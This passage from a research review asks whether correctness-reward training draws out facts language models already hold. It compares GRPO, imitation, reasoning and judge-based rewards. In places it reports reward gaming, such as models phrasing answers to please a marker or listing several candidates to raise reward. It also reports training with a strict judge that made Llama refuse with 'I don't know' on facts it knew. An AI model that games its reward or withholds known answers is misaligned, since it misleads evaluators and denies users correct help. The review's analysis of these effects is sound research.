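| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 62.4% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 64.4% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Correctness reward | 46.4% | 69.9% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

The correctness reward raised the scores of all three models on the first three sets, by 10 percentage points on average. PPO worked about as well as GRPO. Larger models gained as much as smaller ones. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 21.4% to 34.1% and Qwen2.5 72B from 34.6% to 49.6%. On SimpleQA, where the models had started at around 4% or 5%, one improved slightly and two got slightly worse. They rarely produced a right answer there for training to reinforce.

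Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model barely helped. That makes sense if the right answer is in the model but is not the one it gives most often.

Some of the gain on Natural Questions could come from learning what kind of answer the set requires, which had also affected GPT-3's scores. But supervised fine-tuning should teach that too, and it added at most 3 points for each of the three models. Training on one set of questions also improved scores on the others, except SimpleQA.

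The marking is a more serious concern. People checked 200 of the marker's verdicts, 100 from before training and 100 from after. The marker never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected some right ones. Before training, people accepted 56 answers and the marker accepted 45. Afterwards, people accepted 64 and the marker 59, so the marker's count rose by 14 and the people's by only 8. These samples are too small to use for correcting the main results, but part of the improvement may come from the trained models phrasing right answers in a way the marker is more likely to accept.

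A correctness reward does not improve recall in every setting. When Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same method as a baseline in *From Storage to Access*, the gains were much smaller. Qwen2.5 7B went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions and from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA, while Qwen3 8B gained about a point on each. The researchers had trained the models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with up to ten retrieved facts in the prompt, none of which contained the answer. The models may have learned to use those facts instead of their memory. The researchers may also have tuned the baseline less carefully than their own method.

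### Which facts came out

Yang and colleagues also looked at the test questions that each model had originally got wrong. They drew 128 samples per question from the original model and counted the correct answers. On Natural Questions, reward training corrected about 84% of the failures with at least 65 correct samples and about 52% of those with 9 to 16. Where no sample had been correct, it still corrected 6% to 13%.

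This is close to what the formula predicts, even though none of these questions had a reward. The last group is the most interesting because the model seemed not to know those answers at all. The earlier samples may have contained some of them in a form that the marker rejected, and a few may be lucky guesses. But 128 samples can easily miss a rare answer, since one with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of never appearing.

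Sampling more answers gave similar results. A trained model's first one or two attempts were often as successful as 16 or 32 attempts by the original model. With 256 attempts each, the two performed almost equally well. The original model could therefore already produce most of the facts that training brought out, but too rarely to be useful.

The models gained most from training on questions they had seemed unable to answer. Yang and colleagues grouped the training questions by how many of 128 sampled answers had been right, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Training on questions with no right answers recovered 83% of the full gain on average, compared with 70% for questions with 3 to 64 right answers and 31% for those with 65 or more.

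The way GRPO weights correct answers helps explain this. The team drew five samples per question in each of eight passes. If one of the five is right, its advantage is (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. If four are right, each gets only 0.5, and if all five are right, each gets zero. A rare correct answer therefore changes the policy much more than a common one. A correct answer with a probability of 0.5% has an 18% chance of appearing in the 40 training samples, and it appears more often once training has reinforced it.

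*Inside-Out* describes answers that a probe could identify but that the model never produced in 1,000 samples. These are a harder case, because training could get the model to produce them only by improving its recall in general.

### Training on facts the model had never seen

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated recall from learning in a different way. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear close together in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They trained on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared close together, and tested on 208 whose subject and answer did so more than 100 times. Qwen3 8B had failed each of these questions three times.

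The two sets also covered different kinds of fact. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test asked about composers, parents, capitals and the like. The model could not have learned the test answers from the training questions.

After training with a correctness reward, the model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 7.05%, compared with 0.64%.

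The starting score of 0% is a little misleading, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had failed. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 73% chance of failing it three times in a row, so it would have answered some of these questions correctly on a fourth attempt without any training. The supervised result is a fairer baseline. Dolma is also only a stand-in for the text that Qwen's developers used. Training rewarded any response that contained an acceptable answer, so a policy could increase its reward by naming several candidates. If the test used the same rule, this would inflate the result.

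Zhang and colleagues then varied the training method while keeping the questions and settings the same.

| Training | Test questions right, out of 208 |
|---|---|
| Imitating the known answers | 2 |
| Imitating its own right answers, sampled once | 5 |
| Imitating its own right answers, resampled for every batch | 20 |
| GRPO, answers sampled once | 7 |
| GRPO, answers resampled on every pass through the data | 16 |
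| GRPO, answers resampled before every update | 21 |

Most of the difference came from fresh samples. As the policy improves, it starts to produce correct answers that the original model almost never gave, and a fixed set of old samples doesn't contain them.

#### Do wrong answers need a penalty?

GRPO makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, while imitation trains only on the right ones. With fresh samples for every batch, imitation got 20 questions right and GRPO got 21, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that penalizing wrong answers adds little. Yang and colleagues, whose GRPO models beat rejection fine-tuning by 7 to 12 points on Natural Questions, concluded that it matters a great deal.

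Neither result is conclusive. The one-question difference in Zhang and colleagues' test has a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 points in favour of imitation to 4.8 points in favour of GRPO. An advantage of 4.8 points would be almost half of the total gain. Yang and colleagues had thousands of test questions, but they refreshed the samples for imitation only once per pass through the data, while their GRPO runs refreshed them for every batch of 128 questions, or about 78 times per pass. This difference could explain some of GRPO's lead.

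The choice of training questions may matter too. Yang and colleagues' imitation runs used one right answer per question, regardless of difficulty, while GRPO concentrates on questions the model usually gets wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all the training questions were hard, so GRPO would largely lose this advantage. Running imitation on Yang and colleagues' questions, with fresh samples for every batch, would show how much of the gap is due to the penalty.

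### Reasoning before answering

A model can also recall a fact by writing something first. *Thinking to Recall* compared the same models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer, even with 100 attempts at each question. In some cases it nearly doubled that share. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the gap almost closed by 256 attempts.

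The content of the reasoning didn't always matter. *Thinking to Recall* replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on a set of simpler questions from 45.7% to 55.4%. The model's real reasoning did slightly better, at about 28% and 57%. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and beyond about 2,000 tokens it lowered SimpleQA accuracy.

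In other cases the content of the reasoning clearly did help. The model could not correctly name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but it got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then removed the statement that revealed the answer, switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model still answered correctly.

Facts that a model recalls on its own can also be wrong. On SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

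Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest, as with obscure facts and reversed questions.

#### Training a model to reason about facts

Most reasoning models learned to reason on mathematics and code, which may not be the best preparation for recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used a correctness reward to train OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on TriviaQA, letting it reason before each answer. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly and includes a version trained only to imitate the original model's successful reasoning.

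| Test | Original | Imitation | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

These scores come from a measure that first extracts the answer from the model's reply. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, largely because the model learned to reply in the expected form.

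The gains on other question sets were smaller than on TriviaQA, and the gain on SimpleQA could be due to chance. The reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and did not look noticeably better. Often the trained model just named the right answer sooner. The reward may therefore have worked much as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiment, by making right answers more likely to come up.

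Prompts can achieve some of this without any training. Zhang and colleagues asked models what various medical codes stood for, with four options for each. DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right when it answered directly and 71.7% when a prompt told it to work down through the classification, from the general category to the specific code. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, got 77.8% and 79.2%. Much of what separated the two models was evidently in how they approached the question. (Chen and colleagues had found R1 less accurate than V3, but they tested long answers, not single facts.)

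Training on a reasoning model's answers was less effective. A version of Qwen2.5 32B trained on R1's responses got 37.5% of the medical codes right when answering directly, about the same as the ordinary instruction-tuned version's 37.9%. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the R1-trained version's wrong responses and found that in 80% of them, it wrote phrases such as "wait" but never really abandoned its first guess.

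Ying and colleagues tried to make the recalled facts visible. In the first stage of their method, a policy writes down facts that seem to be missing from the prompt, and a separate model whose weights never change tries to answer using them. The policy earns a reward if the answer is right. In the second stage, the policy answers the questions itself. A language model rated over 80% of the added facts as true, useful and impossible to work out from the prompt. But on Qwen2.5 7B, the complete method averaged 38.9% on four unfamiliar sets of questions, compared with 38.2% for RECITE, an existing prompting method that has the model write out relevant knowledge before answering. On Qwen3 8B, the method reached 41.4%, while the original model got 39.3% just by reasoning.

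### A judge in place of the answer key

All these gains depended on knowing the right answers to the training questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested training in which a language model judges the answers without an answer key. In 814 runs, they trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on short factual questions, using various graders. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

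Even graders that knew the answers hardly improved recall. On new questions, they turned 1.5 to 2 wrong answers in every hundred into right ones, and 1.1 to 1.5 right answers into wrong ones. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", so that the policies had to answer everything, accuracy was within half a point of the original models'. (This leaves out runs that had collapsed into refusing almost every question.)

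That is far from Yang and colleagues' average gain of 10 points. The gap may be partly due to Yue and Vance's KL penalty, which was 200 times as strong, and their use of only 750 training questions per run. The credit for "I don't know" may matter even more. If the right answer comes up in 2% of samples, attempting an answer earns 0.02 points on average and declining earns 0.5. The policy learns to decline, and the rare right answers stop appearing before training can reinforce them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, questions with rare right answers were the most useful. Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" may therefore make it more honest but limit what it learns to recall.

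#### Knowledge that training hid

One judge, Qwen3.5 9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the original models' answers at its default setting, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer every question. The researchers then made the judge stricter, and it accepted only 35%. After training with the strict judge, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire, a question it had previously answered correctly 32 times out of 32.

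It did the same for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states it had known. Only 17 of the training questions asked for a capital of this kind. Llama had answered 12 correctly, but the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. It had not rated them as wrong, but the strict setting required more than a 98% chance of being correct. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance for the Roman Republic.

With "I don't know" blocked, Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so most of the facts were still in the model. Training had stopped the model from stating facts it previously gave readily, which is the opposite of eliciting latent knowledge.

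To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 correct answers. Llama refused 31% of new questions about the capitals of former states when all 12 were accepted, and 97% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to doubt the same answers. The usual statistics didn't reveal it either, because the judges' policies refused about as many questions overall as policies trained on equally frequent random rejections.

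Answer keys can do similar damage when they are too rigid. On Natural Questions, the key rejected more than a third of right answers because their wording didn't match. Four of six Qwen runs learned to say "I don't know" to everything. The models from these runs seem to have lost the knowledge as well, because they got only 4% of new questions right when forced to answer, compared with 26% for the original model.

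The researchers also tried training without an answer key or a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the original model and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise they rewarded "I don't know". This scored an average of 0.2 points lower than using the answer key, on a 100-point scale, and kept about nine in ten of the capitals. The method works well for teaching a model when to answer, but it can't bring out a right answer that the model rarely gives, because it rewards only the model's most common answer or "I don't know".

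### Human preferences and base models

Yue and Vance's judges were language models that estimated whether an answer was correct, not reward models trained on human comparisons. No published experiment seems to directly test whether a reward learned from human comparisons brings out unstated knowledge.

Older results give only indirect evidence. Bai and colleagues found that training on human preferences improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, but *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reported that accuracy on a multiple-choice version fell by 25% on average after preference training. Most of that drop came from the supervised stage, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the reward. A model can also do better on TruthfulQA by avoiding popular misconceptions, without recalling any obscure facts.

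A learned reward doesn't have to be limited to what human labellers know. Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a reward model on Claude's own labels, and it produced an assistant about as good as one trained with human labels. If a model's labels reflect its own knowledge, a reward model trained on them might reward correct facts that human labellers would miss. But the researchers tested the assistant's general quality, not whether it could recall more facts.

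The choice of starting models also limits the evidence. Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Yue and Vance all started from instruction-tuned models, and Ma and Hewitt started from a reasoning model. If earlier training had made some facts harder for these models to state, reward training may partly have undone that damage. A base model might gain less because it has no such damage to undo, or more because it has not yet been trained to answer questions.

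Zhang and colleagues' medical-code test included a base model, Qwen2.5 32B. When answering directly, it got 22.1% right, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 37.9% for the instruction-tuned version and 48.2% for the reasoning version. With the prompt that walked through the classification, they scored 40.4%, 46.9% and 50.5% respectively. The prompt alone closed most of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model's direct score. At least on this test, much of the base model's apparent lack of knowledge came from how it approached the question.

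Developers trained these public models in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a reward. A cleaner test would train the same base model twice on the same questions, once with an answer key and once with a reward model trained on labellers' choices. Comparing the two on facts that neither run covered would show how much knowledge stays hidden because labellers don't recognise the right answer.
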